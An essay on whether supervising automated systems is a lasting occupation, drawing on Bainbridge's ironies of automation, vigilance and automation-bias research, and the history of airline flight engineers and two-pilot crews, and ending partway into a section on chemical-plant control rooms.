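# Is supervising automated systems a durable occupation or a transitional one?

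## What supervising an automated system involves, and how to tell whether the job lasts

When a machine takes over a task, an employer often keeps a person on to supervise it. A supervisory job is paid work that consists mainly of watching an automated system, checking its output or taking over when it fails. Airline pilots and radiologists are the usual examples. Others include control room operators in chemical plants, remote assistants who help stuck robotaxis, annotators (people paid to label data or rate an AI model's answers) and programmers who review the work of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves). Some of these jobs have existed for decades, others for a few years. How long they last depends on how good the machines get, how well people can keep doing the work and who is willing to pay for it.

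Engineers call the work supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compared it to managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results. A person in charge of a machine similarly plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes if necessary, and learns from what happened. The definition is loose enough to include a lift operator who presses a button to reopen the doors for a late passenger. Sheridan and Hennessy also pointed out that one supervisor with one computer can direct many machines at once. The supervision ratio, which is the number of machines or the volume of machine output that one person oversees, therefore has no natural ceiling, and this explains much of the economics of these jobs.

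Sorting supervisory work into three tasks helps in judging whether a job will last. Monitoring means watching a running process in case something goes wrong, and a whole shift may pass without any need to act. Checking output, or verification, means establishing whether a finished piece of work, such as a scan report, a labelled image or a change to a program, is correct and fit for use. Taking over means doing the task oneself, usually at short notice and because something has already gone wrong. Most supervisory jobs mix these tasks. A pilot mainly monitors and takes over, while an annotator does little except check. The mix matters because an employer can use alarms for much of the monitoring and can check a sample instead of every item, but neither measure helps when somebody has to take over.

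### Bainbridge's argument

The most influential account of what goes wrong in such jobs is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argues that designers regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and try to remove as much of the operator's work as possible. They automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator with the tasks they could not think how to automate. Nobody chose those tasks because they suit a person or belong together.

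Operators can also lose their skills when a plant is automated. Experienced process operators move a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. This manual skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent a long time watching an automatic controller may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the plant behaves is also hard to recall unless it is used often. Operators need to know what the process is currently doing too, and that knowledge lasts only for a shift. Those who controlled plants by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before they touched it. An operator who has to step in suddenly lacks this knowledge. Lost skill matters more during a takeover, because something unusual has probably gone wrong and the situation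 calls for more skill than normal running does.

Bainbridge also argued that the first people to monitor an automated plant had previously run it by hand, and relied on skills their successors would never acquire. This matters for how long these jobs last because, if she is right, a good safety record in the first decade or two of automation is weak evidence about safety in the third.

Bainbridge thought monitoring an automated system was close to impossible, for two reasons. First, people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens, so the plant needs automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Second, the controller works faster and takes more variables into account than a person can, so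 the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable, even though the company installed the controller because it thought the operator's judgement was inadequate.

Keeping operators in practice costs money. They can take manual control for a short period each shift or train on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. Operators of systems that break down often get this practice on the job, so the most reliable systems may need the greatest spending on training, for skills that people almost never use. Bainbridge did not say what this implies for the labour market, but every improvement in the machine makes a competent supervisor more expensive per useful intervention, and an employer will be tempted to settle for a less competent supervisor or do without one.

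Bainbridge expected that automated systems would always have substantial human involvement, and gave two examples of why: automating some modes of operation costs more than the product is worth, and the public will not accept high-risk systems with no person in them. Both reasons are sensible, but neither looks permanent, because costs fall and the public gets used to things.

### Watching badly and trusting too much

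*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies, and two of its claims about human weakness need separate evidence. Evidence for the half-hour limit on attention goes back to the Second World War. British radar observers searching for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more blips on their screens as a flight went on, despite long training and an obvious motive to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, volunteers watched a clock hand tick round and pressed a button whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. The double jump came about 12 times per half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*, and a session usually lasted two hours. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent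 after the first 30 minutes and then declined more gradually. Psychologists call this decline in the ability to notice rare events over a period of watching the vigilance decrement. Many later experiments also found it, with at least half of the loss occurring in the first 15 minutes.

Bainbridge's "impossible" is stronger than Mackworth's data support, since the fall was 10 percent. But Mackworth's signals came every two or three minutes, while a dangerous fault in a good plant may come once in several years, and people detect a smaller proportion of signals when signals are rarer. The laboratory results therefore probably overstate how well people monitor a very reliable machine, though that is an extrapolation. Some experiments also found little or no decline over several hours when observers watched complicated displays, where a signal could appear at any of 6 to 36 sources, although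 the observers missed many signals throughout.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from its background, become more reluctant to report one, or stop looking for a while. If reluctance is the main cause, part of the decrement is a reasonable response to experience, because someone who has learned that faults are very rare will want more evidence before reporting one. That part may be hard to remove through training.

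The other weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output and to miss problems it does not flag. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the term to people who rely too heavily on AI systems, but the classic experiment used a much simpler machine. In the experiment, described in Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka's team had told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges were always reliable.

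The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, even though they had accurate gauges in front of them. Blind trust in the aid does not explain this, because students afterwards estimated its reliability at about 81 or 82 percent, below the actual 94 percent.

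Yet the group with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked, and students who had it gave about six fewer than those without it on the 12 events where it failed. If those rates stayed fixed, the aid would be worth having until it failed on roughly a fifth of all events. An employer who looked only at the total would be right to install it, but would also end up with staff who were much worse at catching its mistakes. The exercise also gave every event the same weight, whereas in a real cockpit some events matter more than others.

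It is less certain whether professionals in real control rooms show the same trade-off, with better routine results but worse results after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and found no such trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not properly tested for it. (DOA is the degree of automation, and they call the trade-off the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall further.) This disagreement is a good reason to examine each occupation's own record instead of extrapolating from experiments on students.

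Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) raise a more basic objection in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They think the field has been wrong to treat people as the faulty component. The work people do always differs from what designers imagined, and people improvise to make up the difference. In one of their examples, operating theatre staff had to relabel channels and rearrange the display of a new monitoring system before each heart operation, because otherwise they could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure. If they are right, supervisors do useful work that appears in no job description, and a company that removes them may find out what that work was only afterwards.

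### Three outcomes and five measures

As the machine improves, a supervisory job can persist, be deskilled, or disappear. Persisting here means that roughly as many people or more hold the job, at comparable pay and with comparable skill. In deskilling, people still hold the job, but it requires less skill, or they keep less, because the machine now does the work that used to build it. These outcomes can combine. A job may be deskilled over twenty years and then disappear, and a shrinking occupation may keep a small, very capable core.

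Five measures, applied to every case, make the outcomes easier to tell apart.

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | How many people hold the job | It can grow while each machine needs fewer people |
| Supervision ratio | Machines, or volume of output, per person | It rises with better machines but also with careless checking |
| Pay | Earnings compared with similar work | It can stay high after the skill has gone |
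| Unaided performance | How well people do the task when the automation is off or has failed | Good routine results can hide a decline |
| Who insists on the human | Law, liability, customers or technical need | The stated reason may not be the one that keeps the job alive |

The warning about pay comes from Bainbridge, who noticed that operators reduced to monitoring insisted on high wages as the last sign of their former status. Bainbridge also knew of a plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless a manager was present, so workers evidently care about using their skill as well as about money.

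The most important question is who insists on having a human, because the answer largely determines what would have to change for the job to end. If the system needs a supervisor for technical reasons, the next improvement in the machine could end the job. If the law requires a minimum number of qualified people to run the system, the job can survive long after the technical need has gone, then end quickly when a regulator rewrites the rule. Liability keeps a person in place when a company or its insurer wants someone answerable for the result. Customers may also simply prefer a person, in which case the job lasts as long as they will pay for one.

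### The arithmetic of checking jobs

For work that consists of checking output, an accounting identity links the number of jobs to the amount the machine produces:

jobs = volume × share checked × time per check ÷ hours per worker

Suppose a system produces a million items a year and people check all of them, at six minutes each. That takes 100,000 hours, or 62.5 full-time workers at 1,600 hours a year each. If the system improves and volume rises fivefold, to five million items, but the employer decides that checking one item in ten is enough, the checking falls to 50,000 hours and the number of jobs halves to about 31. The supervision ratio rises tenfold, from 16,000 items per worker to 160,000. At that sampling rate, volume would have to reach ten million items to keep all 62.5 jobs.

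Longer checks can offset a fall in the share of items checked. An employer who checks only a tenth of the items will probably try to choose the doubtful ones, which take longer. If each takes 12 minutes instead of six, checking a tenth of the five million items again requires 100,000 hours, and all 62.5 jobs remain. The claim that verification is becoming the scarce resource as AI makes production cheap is therefore a forecast that the share checked and the time per check will not fall fast enough to cancel the growth in volume. The identity cannot test that forecast, because it holds by definition. It is useful mainly for making people say which of the four quantities they expect to change.

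It also needs adjusting where someone must be present all the time. A rule that one qualified person must be in the control room every hour of the year creates 8,760 hours of work, or about five and a half jobs, whether the plant runs at full output or a tenth of it. Under such a staffing minimum, the number of jobs does not fall when the machine improves or rise when it produces more.

A fall in the time per check is the hardest change to interpret. The time may drop from six minutes to two because a better tool shows the checker where to look, or because the checker has begun to approve the machine's output, including its mistakes, much as Skitka's students often followed the aid's wrong instructions. The payroll will be the same in both cases, and an employer can tell them apart only by planting known errors in the work and counting how many the checkers catch.

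## The flight engineer and the two pilots on airline flight decks

Airlines have automated away the flight engineer's supervisory job but kept the pilots'. A large long-distance airliner of the late 1940s could have five people on its flight deck: a captain, a copilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Clearer voice radio made the radio operator unnecessary, and equipment that calculated the aircraft's position replaced the navigator. Widebody airliners still had at least a captain, a copilot and a flight engineer until the early 1980s, according to the aviation news site Key.Aero. Today two pilots fly even the largest airliners, with relief pilots on board for very long flights.

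The number of crew on the flight deck rose before it fell. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) begins its chronology in 1931, when most US airliners flew with one pilot and the rules required a copilot only on the largest. A crew of two became normal on domestic routes from 1933. Pan American then began carrying a mechanic on some aircraft to make repairs in flight or at remote stops, and in 1935 it gave the flight engineer a formal station on its flying boats. In 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft certified for a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds, including types already in service. Most manufacturers and the airlines' trade association had opposed the requirement. Airline representatives said that domestic flights no longer needed any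 of the engineer's old duties, such as servicing aircraft at isolated stations. The job was therefore both required by regulation and criticized as unnecessary more than thirty years before it disappeared.

### What the engineer did and what replaced it

*Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (Cole, Wallen and Whiting, 1958) records that US regulations defined a flight engineer as someone whose main duty in flight was "to assist the pilots in the mechanical operation of an airplane". The engineer sat behind the pilots at a separate panel of gauges and switches, watched the engines, moved fuel between tanks to keep the aircraft balanced, checked hydraulic pressure, shared the electrical load among the generators and controlled the cabin's air pressure. When a pump or generator failed, the engineer isolated it and rearranged the rest. Most of this work was monitoring, though the engineer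 occasionally took over one system while the pilots went on flying the aircraft.

Manufacturers removed cockpit work in stages. For the DC-9, a short-haul jet that entered service in the mid-1960s, Douglas simplified the aircraft's systems and put every control within reach of either pilot and every indicator within view of both, which left no panel for a third person to tend. The DC-9-80 of 1980 added a flight guidance system run by two digital computers, each able to control the whole system if the other failed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US safety regulator, counted ten cockpit changes that reduced the pilots' workload compared with the previous model. McLucas and colleagues report that nine of them eliminated a task.

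Boeing's 757 and 767, which followed in the early 1980s, automated the monitoring itself. Flight engineers had to scan dozens of gauges for any that were out of range. On the new aircraft, a computer compared the readings with their limits and displayed a message when something needed attention. Boeing told McLucas and colleagues that this arrangement operated and monitored the systems more reliably and accurately than a third crew member could. The claim is plausible for faults that the designers had foreseen, because they could specify the limits for a fuel tank or a generator in advance, and a computer is not subject to the vigilance decrement.

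### Two unions and one seat

The early labour disputes were about who would sit in the third seat. In 1958 Eastern Air Lines employed about 600 flight engineers, and 109 of its 192 aircraft were heavy enough to need one. The Flight Engineers' International Association wanted the third crew member to be a highly qualified mechanic. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) wanted a qualified pilot who also held an engineer's certificate. Eastern had ordered its first jets, and each union warned that its members would not fly them unless the airline met its demand. After the engineers threatened to strike, President Eisenhower appointed Cole and colleagues to investigate. They concluded that the dispute was mainly between the two groups of employees.

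In 1961 the National Mediation Board settled a dispute over the third seat at one airline in the pilots' favour. The decision set off labour action at other airlines and led to a presidential commission on the rights of the pilots' and flight engineers' unions. Over the following years, the seat at many US airlines became a pilot's first job, held for a few years before promotion to copilot. As a result, when the seat was later eliminated, most of the people whose careers might have ended with it were already waiting to move on.

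Soon afterwards, in 1965, the FAA dropped the 80,000-pound rule for newly designed aircraft and began to judge the minimum crew by workload, as McLucas and colleagues recount. It certified the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967. From then on, union contracts kept a third crew member on only some aircraft. A federal arbitration panel assigned three-person crews to United's 737s in 1970, and Western, Wien and Frontier accepted the same arrangement. An arbitrator let Aloha Airlines use two-person crews in 1971 because it flew in good weather and light traffic. Frontier's pilots gave up the third crew member in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike over the issue in 1977, and the dispute lasted until a board appointed by President Carter got them to accept two-person crews in 1979. United, which had received its first 737 in 1968, flew the type with three people until 1981,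 according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

For more than a decade, some airlines flew the 737 with two people on the flight deck and others flew it with three. The number depended on each airline's contract, since the work was the same.

### The 1981 Task Force

The FAA certified the DC-9-80 for two pilots in August 1980, and ALPA objected. On March 5, 1981, President Reagan appointed three people to settle the dispute: John McLucas, a former head of the FAA; Fred Drinkwater, a NASA test pilot; and Lieutenant General Howard Leaf of the Air Force. They had 120 days to say whether the certification was proper and whether two people could safely fly the coming generation of jets, including the 757 and 767. They held ten days of public hearings, rode in cockpits on dozens of flights, visited manufacturers in the United States and Europe, and had specialists from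 NASA and the Air Force review the data.

The unions argued that a third person added a margin of safety when several things went wrong together, not that aircraft with two pilots were unsafe. They said a third pair of eyes would help avoid collisions as air traffic got heavier. The third person could also deal with the cabin crew, the airline's radio calls and failed equipment while the pilots flew, and could help if one of the pilots collapsed. ALPA also thought the FAA had measured the wrong thing. Douglas's main method listed the physical actions a crew had to perform and the time available for them, and Douglas conceded that this left out mental effort. ALPA pointed out that crews had made numerous errors in the test flights even though their workload was supposedly low. The union wanted ordinary airline pilots to fly difficult scenarios in a full simulator before the FAA certified any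 new aircraft.

Manufacturers and airlines replied that a third crew member with little to do would get bored and distract the two pilots. The 1980 safety record also supported their case. The certified-route airlines had no fatal accident that year in more than four million passenger operations, and aircraft with two-person crews made up about 24 percent of the scheduled US airline fleet and about 42 percent of its passenger departures.

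Each side had presented accident statistics that favoured it. Boeing found that jets with two-person crews were safer. ALPA found the opposite for short and medium routes, after including several types of turboprop in the two-person group. McLucas and colleagues distrusted both and built their own database of 230 accidents to US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named the crew as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

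| US passenger jets, 1971–1980 | Crew of two | Crew of three |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747. Three-person crews did better in the bottom row. The Task Force reasonably preferred to count by departure because most accidents happen near airports, but which crew looks better depends on that choice.

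The unions' best evidence came from confidential reports that pilots and controllers send to NASA about their own mistakes. The Task Force's analysts repeated ALPA's work on these reports and agreed that two-person crews probably reported straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews. They also looked at near-collisions in which a three-person crew had seen the other aircraft in time to avoid it. The third crew member had seen it first in 37 percent of those cases, slightly more than an equal share, despite having the worst view. The figure does not show how often one of the pilots would have noticed the aircraft a moment later. The Task Force set this evidence aside because the reports were voluntary and unverified, and because its analysts had to guess the size of many of the crews.

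On July 2, 1981, the three members reported unanimously that two people could safely fly the DC-9-80, that the FAA had certified it properly, and that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They concluded that two people could also safely fly the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310, provided each passed certification.

The Task Force found the two safety records statistically indistinguishable and inferred that aircraft with two-person crews were at least as safe as those with three. That conclusion was probably right, but it doesn't follow from the finding. With only 74 crew-related accidents to divide between the groups, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The groups also flew different aircraft on different routes. The data did rule out two-person crews being much less safe, since they had by then made more than 19 million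 departures over 14 years. McLucas and colleagues considered that sufficient, and in effect left it to the unions to prove that the third person helped.

They also noticed that pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two-person crews were safe, while pilots who flew in two-person crews thought them just as safe. Expert opinion about whether a supervisor is necessary may partly reflect what the expert is used to.

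### How quickly the job disappeared

The flight engineer's job disappeared from new aircraft almost immediately. Eastern had agreed under union pressure to keep a flight engineer on its 757s, as Key.Aero recounts, but the 757 entered service with two pilots. Boeing delivered its last 727, which had a three-person cockpit crew, in 1984, and a two-pilot version of the 747 entered service in 1989. After that, almost no manufacturer built airliners with a flight engineer's seat.

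The flight engineers themselves took much longer to go. *U.S. Civil Airmen Statistics* (Carter, 1988) lists 38,294 active flight engineer certificates at the end of 1981, the year of the Task Force. The number dipped only slightly in 1982, and by the end of 1987 it was 49,328, 29 percent higher than in 1981.

Those figures count licences rather than jobs. Carter treats a certificate as active if the holder also has a valid medical certificate, so a captain who once worked as an engineer still appears in the total. But part of the rise was real, because airlines were growing, their 727s, DC-10s and older 747s still needed three people, and newly hired pilots often qualified for the engineer's seat first. Employers were training people for the occupation years after manufacturers had designed it out of new aircraft. The last of the work was mostly on freighters. FedEx retired its final 727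 in 2013, 32 years after the Task Force reported. Flying's *Pilot Population Dashboard 2025* lists flight engineers among the certificate types in decline since 2016.

A supervisory job built into expensive equipment can last as long as the equipment does. To save a flight engineer's salary on a 727, an airline had to replace the aircraft, because even with better software someone still had to work the panel. A job does not have this protection if the employer can change the machine with an overnight update.

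### The pilots who stayed

The number of pilots grew while the engineers were disappearing. Airline transport certificates, the highest grade of US pilot licence, rose from 70,311 in 1981 to 91,287 in 1987, according to Carter. Infoplease's *Active Pilot Certificates Held* lists 141,596 for 2000, about twice the 1981 number. These figures again count licences, not working pilots, and until 2013 US airlines had to have certificates only for their captains, but growth on that scale is hard to explain without more pilots at work. The number of pilots grew because airlines flew more aircraft and each cockpit still needed two pilots, however good its autopilot was.

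Pay has not followed automation in any obvious way. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put median annual earnings for airline pilots, copilots and flight engineers at $129,250 in 2004, $103,210 in 2010 and $226,600 in 2024. After inflation, earnings fell by nearly a third in six years, then recovered to slightly above their 2004 level. Cockpits changed little over this period, but airline finances and the supply of pilots changed a great deal. Several large US airlines went through bankruptcy and cut wages in the 2000s, and after the pandemic airlines could not hire fast enough. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that the larger airlines filled their vacancies with pilots from regional airlines, and that one airline withdrew regional service from 29 airports in 2022. The supply of pilots has since been recovering. When the law fixes how many pilots an aircraft must have and training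 them takes years, pilots can be expensive to employ even if the aircraft is on autopilot for most of the flight.

Headcount and pay therefore suggest that the job has persisted, but the evidence on skill is less reassuring. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews several studies of how well airline pilots fly when the automation is off. In the best known, Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

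This finding refines Bainbridge's argument that manual skill and knowledge of the process both fade without use. Casner's pilots had kept much of their manual flying skill but had more trouble maintaining a mental picture of the flight. However, the study had only sixteen participants and compared their abilities at one point in time rather than tracking them over time.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had a much larger group, 126 randomly selected airline pilots, fly a precision approach by hand in a simulator, following the instruments down towards the runway. Recent flight practice predicted how accurately a pilot flew better than total experience or years since flight school. An older captain with thousands of hours may fly less precisely by hand than a junior colleague who has done more of it lately. The study is observational, so some of the link may reflect other differences between pilots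 who get a lot of practice and those who do not. Still, it suggests that skill gained early in a career may not last without recent practice.

The two results are consistent if hand-flying skill fades slowly and comes back with modest practice. A pilot who hasn't practiced recently can keep enough control to complete a flight safely and still be measurably less accurate than a colleague who has. The results conflict if one reads Casner as proof that manual skill lasts without practice.

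### What regulators require

In 2013 the FAA cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand during ordinary flights and training. A 2016 audit by the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation, as summarised by Gan and Gan, found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying manually. The agency was also poorly placed to find out how often these pilots flew by hand.

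An older, narrower rule requires a US airline pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in an approved simulator, within the previous 90 days. This stops pilots from returning to work after a long absence without any preparation. But the rule covers only takeoffs and landings, so a pilot can satisfy it without hand-flying at cruising altitude, navigating without the map or diagnosing a false instrument reading during those 90 days. These are closer to the skills that Casner's pilots found difficult. Airlines also test pilots regularly in simulators, which covers some of the gap. Nuclear regulators require reactor operators to spend much more time at the controls.

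### Air France 447

The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows what can happen when a crew has to take over without warning. The Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings had become unreliable.

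The aircraft was still flyable. The pilots needed to hold a steady attitude and a suitable engine setting until the readings came back, which took about a minute at most. Instead, the copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed until the wings stalled and no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded repeatedly, but the crew never lowered the nose long enough to recover. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and did not work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

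French accident investigators found that the copilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. Their situation was very close to the sudden takeover Bainbridge described. They also had to recognise an instrument failure, one of the tasks Casner's pilots later had trouble with.

A single accident cannot show how common such failures are. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings on similar aircraft and landed safely. The case also does not simply support larger crews, because two pilots were at the controls throughout and a third joined them. A second person helps only if that person correctly understands what is happening and says so in time.

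### Could one pilot do it?

Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, so that a long flight would not need extra relief pilots. Single-pilot operations would go further, with only one pilot for the whole flight. European rules currently require two pilots on every jet airliner and on every commercial aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats.

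The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to examine whether one pilot could fly the cruise as safely as two. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines a literature review, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. The experiments used a solo shift of 150 minutes, including the time the sleeping pilot needed to wake up and be briefed. A pilot can already fly alone while a colleague naps, but European guidance limits the nap to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully.

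One experiment in an Airbus A320 simulator studied tiredness, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. Eighty percent of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo shift, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. When the resting pilot had to return early, crews said they found it hard to work as a team again. Yet sleep inertia had no measurable effect on how the crews performed, and they dealt with an engine fire about as well after an interrupted rest as without one. The fire was an easy test, though, because the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when it started.

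The other experiment used an A350 simulator and gave the lone pilot technical failures to handle. Workload varied a lot between crews but could become high after a complex failure, and the researchers concluded that a pilot could complete the recovery alone only if the autopilot still worked. In one scenario the lone pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and nobody corrected the mistake until the second pilot returned and the two reviewed the decision together. Almost all the participants worried about having nobody to check their work.

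Rutten and colleagues also considered particular problems that could arise in flight. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has roughly 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask. Pilots go a little over two hours on average between toilet visits, which is less than the length of the shift. If the lone pilot fell ill, no colleague would be there to notice. In an older simulator study, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to spot a colleague's subtle incapacitation. Rutten's team found no device that could detect the whole range of symptoms as well as a colleague, and thought pilots would reject the more intrusive sensors.

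The researchers concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that flying alone is dangerous. The study had few participants. Manufacturers said that their aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot and support the handover, but did not give the researchers the details, so they could not judge how well the systems would work. The A320 crews had received no specific procedure for briefing a colleague after an aborted rest, which may partly explain their trouble working together again. A manufacturer with a good system could fairly object that nobody has tested it, though EASA could reply that it can hardly approve a system it has not seen.

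Business jets offer some evidence from real flights. From 1984 until September 2026, the FAA allowed trained pilots to fly alone in certain older Cessna Citation jets certified for two pilots. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) gives two main reasons for ending the practice. Many of the training companies had broken the conditions of their exemptions, some with falsified records, and 13 of the 14 exemption holders in one category had already lost their exemption or failed to get it renewed. Accidents were also about twice as frequent as in comparison aircraft over 18 years.

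The FAA notice compares the accident record of Citations flown by one pilot under the exemptions with that of other single-pilot Citations, which the agency had certified under the rules for smaller aircraft. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, however, said in October that the exempted jets' accident record was more than twice that of two-pilot operations, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026). If the notice's description is right, the figure shows little about the value of a second person. It suggests that flying alone is riskier in an aircraft designed for two, or that the training was poor, or that owners used the aircraft differently. The agency also divided accidents by the number of aircraft, not hours flown, so a fleet that flew more would look worse.

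Industry groups have asked the FAA to pause the decision, which they say punishes operators who followed the rules along with those who did not. The US business aviation association suggests allowing single-pilot flight with extra training and approved modifications to the aircraft. AIN reports that Bedford called the suggestion interesting and agreed to keep talking. None of this directly affects airlines, whose rules already require two pilots.

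The positions are further apart on airliners. Manufacturers told the European researchers that existing cockpit automation would allow long periods of solo cruise, which they see as a possible step towards single-pilot flight. Pilot unions, including ALPA and the European Cockpit Association, reject both ideas and want at least two pilots on the flight deck throughout. Pilots have jobs at stake, as they did in 1981. McLucas and colleagues thought it a mistake to explain either side's view by money alone, and that caution seems fair now too.

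### Why the second pilot is still there

Airliners still have a copilot, although the arguments that led to the flight engineer's removal seem to apply to the copilot too. Automation is more reliable than it was in 1981, the copilot often has little to do during the cruise, and the savings would be larger than they were for the flight engineer. There are several reasons why these arguments have not succeeded so far.

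The most important difference between the flight engineer's job and the second pilot's is that they protect against different failures. The flight engineer looked after pumps, tanks and generators. Designers can specify how such equipment normally behaves, and they automate that kind of work first. The second pilot looks after the first pilot, which means noticing a wrong altitude, questioning a bad decision, and recognising that a colleague is ill and then flying the aircraft. The European study found partial substitutes for some of these tasks but no complete substitute for any of them.

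Cutting the crew from three to two also left a second pilot who could take over if the other became incapacitated, which cutting it to one would not. McLucas and colleagues counted 59 cases of a crew member becoming incapacitated in flight on US airlines between 1971 and 1980, or about one every two months. None led to a fatal accident on the certified routes. The Task Force took this as evidence that a third person was unnecessary, because another pilot had been there to take over, but for the same reason the record is an argument against a crew of one.

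Regulators also have no record for single-pilot airliners comparable to the 19 million departures with two-person crews that they could review in 1981. That record existed because the FAA had approved a two-person crew sixteen years earlier for the DC-9, a relatively small aircraft. The burden of proof has also shifted. The Task Force asked, in effect, whether anyone could show that a third crew member made flying safer, and nobody could do so convincingly, whereas EASA's researchers asked whether anyone could show that one pilot was as safe as two. Serious airline accidents are so rare that whoever has to prove a difference in safety, or the absence of one, is likely to fail.

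Finally, nobody has yet shown that flying with fewer pilots would save much money. Rutten and colleagues expected solo cruise to bring new equipment and training costs but no clear economic benefit, assuming that limits on pilots' working hours stayed the same. Changing those limits would mean another fight with the unions. Unlike in the 1960s, when pilots and engineers fought each other over the third seat, no other occupation is seeking the copilot's seat.

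The technical reason is the strongest of these, but it could weaken. Some small aircraft already have a system that can choose an airport and land without help if the pilot collapses. If an airliner could do the same reliably enough, even in bad weather and after other equipment had failed, the need for a spare pilot would mostly disappear. Cross-checking would still be needed, but a computer might do much of it. However, if an airliner could finish a flight with nobody at the controls, the first pilot's job would be in question too.

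## Control rooms in chemical plants and nuclear power stations

Chemical plants, refineries and power stations already run for hours without anyone touching the controls, yet companies still staff their control rooms day and night. Control loops handle most of the routine work. In a loop, a sensor measures something, such as the temperature of a liquid leaving a heater. A controller compares the reading with the value the operator has chosen, called the set point, and moves a valve to reduce the difference. The cycle then repeats.

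Most loops use the same formula. If e is the gap between the set point and the reading, the controller positions the valve according to

valve signal = A × e + B × (e added up over time) + C × (rate of change of e)

Engineers choose A, B and C separately for each loop. The A term responds to the current gap, but alone it usually leaves the liquid slightly off target, because it holds the valve away from its resting position only while a gap remains. The B term keeps growing until the gap is gone. The C term responds to how fast the gap is changing and damps the swings, but engineers often leave it out because it also amplifies noise in the readings.

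A control loop can hold a temperature steady through most disturbances, but it cannot correct for a bad sensor. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller keeps adding heat. Operators therefore still choose the set points, start and stop the plant, and work out what has gone wrong when the readings stop making sense.

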